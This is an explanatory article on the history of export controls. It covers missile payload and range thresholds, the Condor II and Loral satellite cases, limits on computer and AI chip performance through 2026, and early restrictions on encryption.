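In April 1987, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), adopting a common export rule based on what a rocket can do. The regime had 35 members by 2017. Its strictest restrictions apply to Category I, which includes any complete rocket or drone able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Rockets here include missiles, space launchers and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments into the upper atmosphere. Category I also covers major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines, guidance systems and re-entry vehicles, and the facilities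 for making them.

The West German government explained the regime's limits of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres to parliament in the Bundestag's *Höhenforschungs-Raketen und Träger-Technologie-Regime* (1989). It said that a relatively simple nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kilograms and that 300 kilometres was a militarily relevant distance. It added that officials could realistically enforce these limits. The regime began as a supplement to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and its members later extended it to the delivery of chemical and biological weapons.

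Under the MTCR guidelines, governments should apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports in Category I, whatever their purpose. Until further notice, members may not approve the export of Category I production facilities. They may approve other Category I exports only on rare occasions, after the buyer's government has given binding undertakings about use, copying and resale. The exporting government must also take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses the item only for its stated purpose. A private launcher company cannot meet these conditions through a contract with a foreign space agency, because both governments must make commitments.

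Category II contains the rest of the list. It includes complete rockets and drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres with a smaller payload, as well as propellants, materials, test equipment and many parts with civilian uses. Governments consider these exports case by case and have more freedom to approve them. The presumption of denial also applies if a government judges that a listed item, or any missile, is meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Members must also have a catch-all control for unlisted items that may be intended for such a missile.

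A system that contains a Category I part normally counts as Category I too, unless the part cannot be separated, removed or duplicated.

According to its guidelines, the Missile Technology Control Regime is not designed to impede national space programmes, as long as those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. This exception is narrow because almost any country that can launch a satellite has learned much of what it needs to build a missile.

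### A rocket that crosses the line

A rocket with a lighter payload flies further, so a manufacturer could try to stay out of Category I by advertising a heavy payload and a short range. Under the MTCR, officials must account for this trade-off. They must calculate range assuming full fuel tanks and the trajectory that gives the greatest distance, and ignore any operating limits the manufacturer has set.

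Take an imaginary single-stage research rocket that weighs 4,000 kilograms at launch. Propellant makes up 2,000 kilograms, the engine and structure 1,200, and the payload 800. The exhaust leaves the engine at 2,300 metres per second. The rocket's final speed is roughly the exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the launch mass divided by the mass left after the propellant has burned:

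2,300 × ln(4,000 / 2,000) ≈ 1,594 metres per second

Without air resistance or gravity during the burn, a rocket launched at 45 degrees would travel a distance equal to its speed squared divided by gravitational acceleration (9.81 metres per second squared). That gives about 259 kilometres, below the 300-kilometre threshold.

Now the buyer takes out 300 kilograms of instruments and changes nothing else:

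2,300 × ln(3,700 / 1,700) ≈ 1,789 metres per second

The range rises to about 326 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms. The rocket therefore belonged in Category I from the start, even if its maker sold it as able to carry 800 kilograms for 259 kilometres. Air resistance would shorten both flights, and officials would use a more detailed calculation, but a lighter payload would still increase the range.

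Range can also be traded for payload. A launcher that can put only a small satellite into low orbit must accelerate it to nearly 8 kilometres per second, over four times the speed in the example. The launcher might therefore be able to carry well over 500 kilograms a distance of 300 kilometres, which would place it in Category I.

### The European companies behind Condor II

The Argentine Condor programme began before the MTCR and became one of its first targets. In 1979 Argentina hired the West German company Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB), through the Swiss group Consen, to produce a missile that could carry 400 kilograms for 150 kilometres. After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina began work on the much larger Condor II, which was meant to carry 500 kilograms for more than 1,000 kilometres and could have reached the islands from the mainland. Iraq agreed to provide most of the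 money and Egypt acted as a middleman, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonproliferation organisation.

About twenty Western European companies and more than 150 of their engineers contributed to Condor II. Consen managed the technical work. According to NTI, MBB supplied guidance and systems integration, Italy's SNIA-BPD supplied motors, France's Sagem supplied guidance and control, and West Germany's MAN supplied mobile launchers.

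The West German government gave a milder account of MBB's role. In the Bundestag's *Ausländische Aktivitäten deutscher Rüstungsfirmen* (1988), it called the first Condor a weather research rocket and told MPs that MBB had left the Argentine programme in 1985. The two accounts are partly consistent, because the first Condor II contracts dated from 1982 to 1984. They also show that observers could disagree about whether the same rocket was a scientific instrument or a missile.

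The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says the partners bought much of the missile technology illegally in Western Europe. But some of the help was legal. West German officials had licensed exports to Egypt of equipment for testing navigation systems. In 1989 the government disclosed to the Bundestag that a German company had paid the country's aerospace research establishment in 1985 to test a model of Condor II in its wind tunnels. By the time of that disclosure, prosecutors in Munich were investigating suspected unlicensed deliveries to Egypt and Argentina.

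Engineers' work was harder to control. In 1988 the government told MPs that MBB would not have broken the law on weapons of war merely by employing engineers to develop rockets abroad. The Bundestag's *Aufhebbare Achte Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (1990) then required residents of West Germany to get a licence before providing services for most foreign projects to develop, make or test guided rockets that could carry weapons. It also applied to many German citizens living abroad, but exempted European Space Agency projects and work in a group of allied countries. The government justified the rule by citing German technicians' work in Egypt, Argentina and Iraq. If the rule had existed in the late 1970s, it would have covered much of what OTRAG's staff did in Africa.

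Condor II ended without a flight test. The MTCR made it harder for the European suppliers to continue, but the programme had other problems at about the same time. Iraq withdrew its money in 1989, and Egypt left after American prosecutors charged an Egyptian-born engineer, Abdelkader Helmy, with conspiring to export missile materials. Argentina was in an economic crisis and still had serious problems with the guidance system. President George H. W. Bush's administration also warned President Carlos Menem that Argentina could lose American credits if he kept the programme. Argentina dismantled the missile, joined the MTCR in 1993 and gained access to advanced American computers and nuclear technology. Export restrictions probably helped end the programme, but the case doesn't show that they would have stopped a richer and more determined buyer.

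### Drones under a missile agreement

The MTCR does not cover crewed aircraft, so a fighter jet carrying several tonnes of bombs is exempt. A drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres falls into Category I, even if its operator intends it to return after every flight. Officials measure its range as a one-way trip, as they do for a cruise missile.

This rule became a commercial problem for American drone makers such as General Atomics, which makes the Reaper. China has never joined the MTCR and sells armed drones to some of the countries that American companies want to supply. The United States asked the other members to relax the rule for some drones, but the MTCR decides by consensus and they did not agree.

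In July 2020, the United States changed its own practice instead. Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, set out the new approach in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. Officials would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, even when their payload and range put them in Category I. The speed limit roughly separates drones from cruise missiles. The MTCR handbook puts most drones at 360 to 640 kilometres per hour, while cruise missiles typically fly at high subsonic speeds of up to about 900.

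The United States did not need to amend the agreement, because the guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement". In September 2025, the Trump administration went further and decided to review exports of large drones much like exports of crewed military aircraft. The policy has a reasonable technical basis, since a slow reconnaissance drone is a poor substitute for a ballistic missile. But other members can use the same freedom to reinterpret the rules for products their own companies want to sell, and the presumption of denial depends on members rarely doing this.

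### American satellites on Chinese rockets

*Controlling the Uncontrollable?* (Meijer, 2011) counts communications satellites, which are not weapons, among the dual-use technologies that modern military command and communications depend on. In the 1990s, American politicians worried mainly about what China might learn from launching them. The Reagan administration had first agreed to let China launch American-made satellites in 1988, on condition that China safeguarded the technology. For these launches, engineers from private American companies worked with Chinese organisations that also built missiles.

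President Clinton loosened the system in 1996 by moving control of the commercial satellites still on the munitions list from the State Department to the Commerce Department (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 105-850*). *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (2019) describes how, that February, a Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral had tilted during take-off and crashed into a village near the Xichang launch site. It was the third failed Chinese launch of an American-built satellite in just over three years. Hughes, another American company, had built the two earlier satellites.

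Insurers wanted outside experts to review China's investigation before they would cover more launches. The Chinese launch company asked a Loral executive, Wah Lim, to lead the review. He recruited four engineers from Loral, two from Hughes and one from the German company Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retired experts from Intelsat, British Aerospace and General Dynamics. Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the rocket's guidance unit. The reviewers doubted that this explained the flight data, pointed out two other places where the fault might be, and recommended tests. The Chinese engineers then ruled out their first explanation and traced the fault to a different part of the unit.

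Loral's staff sent the review to China in May 1996 without a licence. A Pentagon export analyst found out from an article in a trade newspaper. The Defense Department later concluded that Loral and Hughes had committed a serious violation by providing a "defense service", which under the ITAR can consist entirely of advice.

Loral denied that it had helped to fix the rocket. According to the Congressional Research Service, it said that China had found the cause alone and that Loral's engineers had passed on no significant technology, but it admitted sending the report before consulting the State Department. China changed its diagnosis after receiving the report, which makes it hard to accept that it found the cause alone. The effect on China's missiles is much less certain. A group of US agencies concluded in 1998 that exposure to Western methods of finding faults could make Chinese rockets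 and missiles more reliable. China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002, but nobody has shown how many of them it owed to American advice.

Loral agreed to a $20 million civil settlement in 2002. In 2003, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million.

### Moving satellites back to the munitions list

Congress responded in 1998 with a law that returned commercial satellites to the State Department's munitions list from 15 March 1999. According to *Protecting Sensitive Information at PRC Launch Sites*, the law also addressed some of the criticism of how the Pentagon monitored launches in China.

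Supporters of the law argued that the Commerce Department had been too lenient. Wortzel (2000), in *Export Controls and National Security*, blamed the transfer to Commerce for improvements in the range and accuracy of Chinese missiles. The Loral case is weak evidence for this, because the State Department had licensed that satellite and its rules already prohibited what the company did. Hughes's review of a 1995 launch failure is stronger evidence, because a Commerce Department official cleared the findings for release to China without consulting the Pentagon.

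The change also affected many sales that did not involve launches in China. An American manufacturer now needed a State Department licence to sell an ordinary television satellite to a broadcaster in an allied country, and to discuss much of its technical design with the customer. American companies' share of the world satellite market fell in the following years, and the industry blamed slow and unpredictable licensing.

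Other causes make the size of this effect hard to measure. Demand for satellites dropped after the telecommunications boom ended, and European manufacturers were becoming more competitive. Sanctions over missile proliferation also blocked American satellite exports to China from September 2001, so those sales would have been lost under either list. A fair estimate would have to compare American and European sales to friendly countries, where the sanctions did not apply, before and after 1999.

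European companies' behaviour is more direct evidence that the rules mattered. The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, developed "ITAR-free" satellites with no parts from the American munitions list to avoid the ITAR's re-export rule. Chinese rockets launched several of them. The restriction thus deprived American component makers of some orders and did not keep China out of the commercial launch business.

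Congress partly reversed course in January 2013, when it let the President move satellites off the munitions list again. In 2014 the administration transferred most commercial communications satellites, and many of their parts, to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Congress kept the ban on exporting them to China, or for launch there. The earlier rule had been aimed at China but had applied to sales everywhere for fifteen years.

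### Private launch companies today

Rockets stayed on the US Munitions List when satellites moved to the dual-use list. Private American launch companies such as SpaceX and Rocket Lab therefore work under the ITAR, even when they develop rockets largely for commercial customers.

American rocket companies can earn money from foreign customers without exporting rockets, because these customers usually buy only a launch. The customer sends its satellite to the launch site, and the company keeps the rocket and its designs. But engineers on both sides have to discuss how to attach the satellite and what vibration it must survive, so the company needs State Department approval for the technical information it shares.

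Rocket Lab launches its Electron rocket from New Zealand as well as the United States, so it has to send American rocket technology abroad. The two governments signed an agreement in 2016 on how to protect that technology. Electron can carry only about 300 kilograms to orbit, but like larger rockets, it can carry a heavier payload over a shorter range.

Deemed-export rules also affect whom these companies can hire, although the ITAR do not treat permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum as foreign persons. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had wrongly cited export law to turn away refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX denied this, and the department dropped the case in 2025.

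## Chips and computers controlled by technical limits

The missile agreement's 500-kilogram limit is based on the weight of a simple nuclear weapon. Regulators have no such natural dividing line for the speed of computer chips, because the same model of chip may process radar echoes in a fighter aircraft and phone calls in a mobile mast.

Regulators therefore use a proxy, a measurable property that tends to increase with military usefulness. For chips, it is usually some kind of speed. An exporter can read the figure from the data sheet and a customs official can check it, even if neither knows what the buyer plans to do. But the list then covers some fast chips that no army wants and misses some slow ones that go into weapons.

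Officials often base technical limits on civilian products. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) raised its limit for signal analysers, which measure radio signals, from 40 to 85 megahertz of bandwidth. It doubled the limit to 170 megahertz in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), citing a new Wi-Fi standard. Makers of ordinary Wi-Fi equipment now needed analysers with more bandwidth, though an 85-megahertz analyser was presumably as useful to an army in 2015 as in 2013.

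Some limits indicate military use more directly. A 2001 version of the Commerce Control List's *Category 3* covered many kinds of chip if they could work above 125 degrees Celsius or below minus 55. Few office computers get that hot or cold, but cars and trains sometimes do, so the list exempted chips for them.

### Programmable chips and fast data

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer configures, whereas most chips do a job fixed by their designer. It contains many small blocks of logic and a network of switches between them. The buyer can load a file that connects the blocks into a video encoder, then later load another that turns the same chip into part of a radar. AMD, which bought the FPGA pioneer Xilinx in 2022, is one of the largest makers.

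Under the 2001 control list, a chip with a fixed function had the same legal status as the equipment it was for, so a chip that worked only in a washing machine was as free to export as the washing machine. An FPGA has no function when it leaves the factory, so officials have to classify it by its capacity.

One important measure of an FPGA's capacity is how quickly data can get in and out. Inside the chip, data moves fairly slowly along each of many parallel wires. A serial transceiver gathers those bits and sends them one after another down a single pair of wires at billions of bits per second, and does the reverse with incoming data. A large FPGA has dozens of transceivers.

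Modern radars produce a lot of data because they have many receivers, each of which turns the returning echo into numbers. A receiver that takes a billion samples a second and records each in 14 bits produces 14 gigabits per second (Gb/s), so 36 of them produce 504 Gb/s. As the data arrives, the processor must delay each stream by a slightly different amount and add the streams together, so that echoes from one direction reinforce each other and the rest partly cancel out. If the processor cannot take in data fast enough, the radar must use fewer receivers or a narrower range of frequencies, which makes it worse at separating objects that are close together.

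Some jammers also need to move data quickly, because they record an enemy's radar pulse and send back an altered copy almost at once. But mobile phone masts combine signals from many antennas much as radars do, and network equipment in data centres uses the same transceivers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) added a neighbouring entry for chips that generate precise radio frequencies, it listed a similar mixture of uses: military communications, electronic countermeasures, radar and the testing of civilian telecoms equipment.

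### The FPGA entry and its history

The entry for FPGAs on the Commerce list is 3A001.a.7, and the Wassenaar and EU lists contain matching text. It covers a chip that meets either of two tests:

- it has more than 700 single-ended digital inputs/outputs; or
- its "aggregate one-way peak serial transceiver data rate" is 500 Gb/s or more.

An input/output is a connection through which the chip exchanges signals with the rest of the circuit board, and "single-ended" means that each signal uses only one wire. The exporter calculates the aggregate data rate by multiplying the number of transceivers by the highest one-way speed of a single transceiver.

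Earlier versions of the entry used different criteria. In 2001 it covered any programmable chip with more than 30,000 usable gates (small circuits that each carry out a single logical step), a typical gate delay below 0.4 billionths of a second, or a switching frequency above 133 megahertz. The criteria in a later version were more than 200 digital inputs/outputs or a count of "system gates".

In June 2013 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the gate count, which it called an "arbitrary and problematic metric", with an aggregate data rate limit of 200 Gb/s. The same rule raised the input/output limit from more than 200 to 500 or more. The bureau adopted the present figures in May 2015, citing recent advances in FPGAs and a wish to reduce controls on used devices.

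Two chips that Xilinx designed, the mid-range Kintex-7 XC7K325T and the much larger Virtex-7 XC7VX690T, show the effect. The figures are for the fastest version of each.

| | Kintex-7 XC7K325T | Virtex-7 XC7VX690T |
|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | 16 | 80 |
| Peak one-way rate of each | 12.5 Gb/s | 13.1 Gb/s |
| Aggregate rate | 16 × 12.5 = 200 Gb/s | 80 × 13.1 = 1,048 Gb/s |
| Maximum inputs/outputs | 500 | 1,000 |
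| 2013 limits (500 inputs/outputs or 200 Gb/s) | Covered | Covered |
| 2015 limits (over 700 inputs/outputs or 500 Gb/s) | Not covered | Covered |

The Kintex-7 exactly met both 2013 limits. With one fewer transceiver, its aggregate rate would have been 187.5 Gb/s, below the limit, but its 500 inputs/outputs would still have put it on the list. In 2015 the entry stopped covering the chip, though the chip itself had not changed. Chips with 200 to 700 inputs/outputs then fell under a lighter entry, 3A991, which requires a licence for far fewer destinations.

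The test doesn't limit how many chips a customer may buy. Three of these Kintex-7 chips have a combined rate of 600 Gb/s, more than the limit for a single chip. They aren't a perfect substitute for one larger chip, because they need some of their transceivers to communicate with each other, but a radar designer with enough space and power could often work around that.

The European Union extended its own list in an update that took effect in November 2025. The additions included quantum computers, more chipmaking equipment, and advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies, such as programmable logic devices and systems. Changes to the Wassenaar list require consensus, which members have struggled to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. European governments therefore agreed to add some items to the EU list without waiting for Wassenaar.

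### Computers measured in MTOPS

In the 1990s, governments had already tried to control exports of whole computers by limiting their composite theoretical performance, an estimate of a machine's peak speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

The American limit depended on the destination. From January 1996 officials sorted countries into four tiers, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Iran, Iraq and Libya were in tier 4 and could buy almost nothing. The difficult cases, including China, Russia, India and Israel, were in tier 3. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000.

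Ordinary computers soon overtook these figures. In August 2000 President Clinton set a single tier 3 limit of 28,000 MTOPS. By early 2001 the limit was 85,000, and in January 2002 President George W. Bush raised it to 190,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993 that together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

Officials set the August 2000 limit just above 26,000 MTOPS because they expected an eight-processor computer with that performance to be widely available early the next year. They gave much less attention to military uses. An earlier study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. The President's report to Congress mentioned 22 applications, although the law required it to cover all of them.

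The main difficulty with an ageing limit is that a computer that can help design a submarine can still do so after faster ones go on sale. Raising the limit therefore gives foreign armies something useful, but leaving it unchanged means officials must license machines that foreign buyers can get elsewhere. A limit based on the civilian market can only keep buyers some distance behind the newest products.

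The civilian forecasts were also sometimes wrong. The 2002 increase rested on a prediction that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early that year. The GAO contacted the ten companies the government had named as makers of these servers and found that only Unisys was producing one. Defense officials said the prediction had come from industry representatives, who also told them that China was the important long-term market. Commerce officials did no formal study of foreign availability because, they said, industry had made its case informally.

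The United States also made this increase before the other Wassenaar members agreed to it. They accepted 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2002 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2003) added it to the American control list a year later.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

MTOPS limits applied to one computer at a time, but a buyer could link many unrestricted computers together. By 1999 builders had used readily available parts to make clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that Clinton set the following year. One cluster was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. The GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective. It quoted the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

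A cluster can be less useful than a single machine with the same rating. Its computers pass data over a network, which slows calculations whose parts depend on each other. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, people had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

The State Department thought governments could no longer control powerful computers effectively, because anyone could build a cluster. But a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 found that clusters did not match the capabilities of stand-alone machines. In its second report, the GAO agreed with the Defense Department and noted that the higher limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build themselves. Clusters made the limits much weaker, but the limits could still inconvenience a buyer whose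 calculations were hard to split into separate parts.

### From MTOPS to adjusted peak performance

By 2000 officials and computer companies agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast the machine could fetch data from memory. It also counted calculations on short numbers, which even cheap processors could do very quickly for sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) found that counting these calculations could overstate a computer's scientific power by up to a factor of two.

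Experts had proposed alternatives since 1999, such as counting processors or measuring the speed of memory and internal connections. Officials rejected these because they were hard to define or needed more confidential data from manufacturers. In 2006 they adopted adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations on long, 64-bit numbers:

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × 64-bit calculations per second)

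The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. Officials chose these weights after comparing how both kinds of machine performed on real applications. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second.

A computer that can perform one trillion 64-bit calculations per second scores 0.3 if it uses ordinary processors, which is below the limit of 0.75, but scores 0.9 and needs a licence if it uses vector processors. The formula thus focused controls on the specialised machines that weapons laboratories valued and few companies could make. Officials chose 0.75 partly because China already had clusters of ordinary processors on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

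The limit still became outdated after the formula changed. By 2012 it was 1.5 weighted teraflops, and the Bureau of Industry and Security doubled it to 3.0 because manufacturers had begun to put eight processor cores on one chip. Some older figures remained in use for a long time. In 2006 one American entry, which covered a few countries under anti-terrorism rules, still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of the Intel 386 processor of the 1980s. Officials kept this threshold and converted it to 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

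### The AI chip limits of October 2022

Another weakness of the 2006 formula was that it understated the performance of AI chips. Its designers had left out calculations on short numbers because these were a poor measure of performance in scientific computing, but AI models run mostly on short numbers. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, but fewer than 20 trillion on 64-bit numbers. To control such chips, officials had to count calculations on short numbers again.

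BIS published its first limits for AI chips on 7 October 2022, as part of a wider American effort, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates from 2018, to restrict China's access to advanced semiconductors. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- its calculations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, came to 4,800 or more; and
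- it could exchange data with other chips, apart from memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

The A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 on processing and exactly 600 on data exchange, so it met both conditions. (A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so 600 gigabytes per second is a far higher rate than the limit for FPGAs.)

Including data exchange in the limits made sense because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that must constantly share their results. Slow connections leave chips idle until data arrives from the others. After their experience with clusters, officials could hope to let China have fast chips as long as those chips were hard to combine.

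Nvidia responded within weeks by selling China the A800, which had the same processing power as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the more powerful H100. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so lowering one figure was enough to exempt a chip. The slower connection was a handicap, but engineers could reduce its effect by arranging the work so that chips communicated less. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

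### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS replaced the test, dropping the condition on data exchange and introducing two new measures. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) presents the new rule as making the controls more effective and less burdensome.

Total processing performance (TPP) is close to the earlier processing score:

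TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

The formula includes the 2 because each operation consists of a multiplication and an addition. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the exporter uses the length that gives the highest score. The A100's score is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as before.

Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0.

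A data-centre chip falls into the stricter group, 3A090.a, if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

A second group, 3A090.b, covers less powerful data-centre chips. They have a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The 2023 rule let exporters send some of these chips to China if they notified BIS first and officials did not object.

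The density limit makes it harder to avoid the TPP limit by selling smaller chips. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. If Nvidia divided the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit of 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4 and all four would need licences.

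Dividing the same design into ten chips would give each a TPP of about 1,580, just under the minimum of 1,600, so they would fall outside both groups. A customer would then need ten times as many chips and many more connections between them, which would cost money and waste electricity. The density test therefore makes combining smaller chips more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

The new limits also covered some consumer products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, had a TPP of about 5,285 and needed a licence for export to China. The company soon released the RTX 4090 D in China, with some of its processing units switched off and a TPP of about 4,708.

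### The H20 and the limits of 2026

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, was on neither list because its TPP was 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density was 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put it in the second group. The table applies each rule's tests to the H20 and three other Nvidia chips, regardless of when they went on sale.

| | A100 | A800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
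| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Data exchange with other chips (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| October 2022 test | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| October 2023 test | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The 2023 limits achieved officials' aim of reducing the processing power of the chips Nvidia sold to Chinese customers. The A800, Nvidia's earlier redesign, had kept all of the A100's processing power, but the H20 had only about 15 per cent of the H100's.

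But TPP does not measure memory. The H20 could read its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100. When an AI model is answering questions, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's data from memory than calculating with it. The H20 was therefore weak for training models but quite good for running them. As companies began to use models that reason at length before answering, running them took a growing share of computing power.

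In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed an export licence, as would any other chip that matched the speed of its memory or of its connections to other chips. Officials later allowed sales again under an arrangement to share the revenue with the government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on 15 January 2026, added memory bandwidth to the published limits and changed how officials review applications for China and Macau. The October 2023 limits still determine which chips need a licence. Officials had presumed that they would refuse applications for the two destinations. They now consider an application case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

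These figures fit the products that the rule gives as examples. Nvidia's H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so it only just qualifies. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, defended the change by arguing that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But the H200 was as capable as before, and the highest TPP that China could hope to buy had risen from under 4,800 to nearly 21,000 in little more than two years.

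The 2026 rule also adds a new limit on total shipments. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. This limits how much computing power China can assemble from any one model, although a company with several qualifying models can sell some of each.

Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay American orders, and the buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. Under the earlier limits, officials relied mainly on the manufacturer's own figures.

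### Why companies prefer a number

A published limit lets a company work out its legal position before it spends money. Designing an advanced chip takes several years and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers who know that the limit is a TPP of 4,800 can decide at the start whether to build one product for every market or a slower version for some. The limit also treats competitors alike, so a small firm with a chip of 4,700 has the same right to export it as Nvidia would.

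The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) offered chip factories "objective, bright-line rules" to give them certainty. A factory that makes chips to a customer's design may not know how fast the finished product will be, so the rule let it rely on a simpler figure, the number of transistors. Officials would presume that an advanced chip exceeded the AI limits unless the factory had evidence from an approved packaging company that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-speed memory, the figure was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Scheduled increases let companies plan ahead as a limit becomes outdated, but they depend on officials' guess about how fast the technology will advance.

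Nvidia designed the H20 to fit limits that BIS had published. After the letter of April 2025, it recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for inventory and orders it could no longer use. Officials can reasonably answer that a company that designs a chip to perform just below a limit should expect them to change it. But each time they do so without warning, other companies have less reason to rely on the published limits when planning products.

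## Encryption and the export of knowledge

Customs officers can stop a crate of AI chips at a port, but software and ideas can leave a country without passing through one. A programmer can copy a file to a foreign server, and a mathematician can explain a method at a conference. Export law therefore has to define which kinds of communication count as exports. The longest dispute over that definition was about encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it.

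### When publishing counts as exporting

American rules in the late 1990s defined the export of encryption software very broadly. Judge Betty Fletcher explained in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that they covered both deemed exports and posting the software on a website that people abroad could reach, unless the person who posted it took adequate precautions to keep them out.

This affected teaching as well as trade. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, covered encryption in his course on computers and the law. According to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he worried that he might not be allowed to accept foreign students. The United States has since treated access to an AI model as an export too: in June 2026 it told a developer to get licences before letting any foreign person use its most advanced models, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe in *Sovereign by necessity?*

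### Why encryption was on the munitions list

For most of the twentieth century, governments and armies did nearly all the serious work on codes. This changed in the 1970s, when banks and computer companies needed to protect data. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could tap. The next year the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher designed largely by IBM, for civilian use.

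The munitions list still covered most encryption, whoever made it. The encryption entry included software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality", except for some uses, such as cash machines. Many other entries covered only equipment designed for military use, but under this one a program that a private firm wrote to protect business letters could be a munition because an army could also use it.

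The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had a direct interest in keeping the entry broad. Its deputy director, William Crowell, argued in a court declaration that the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets hide information vital to national security. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) accepted this as the government's reason for the restriction. Ordinary customers wanted the products because of the same ability to protect messages.

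### Warnings and secrecy orders

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineers' association IEEE, warning that its members might break the ITAR by presenting cryptography papers at meetings attended by foreigners. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Hellman and two of his students were due to present work at a symposium that October. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman gave the students' talks himself. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the inventors of the RSA cipher delayed sending out copies of their paper for several months while lawyers considered the risk. Prosecutors brought no charges against either group.

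Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can also forbid an inventor to disclose what is in a patent application, even if nothing is being exported and the inventor paid for all the work. In April 1978 it issued such orders for an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and for a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle. It withdrew both orders within months, after the inventors protested publicly.

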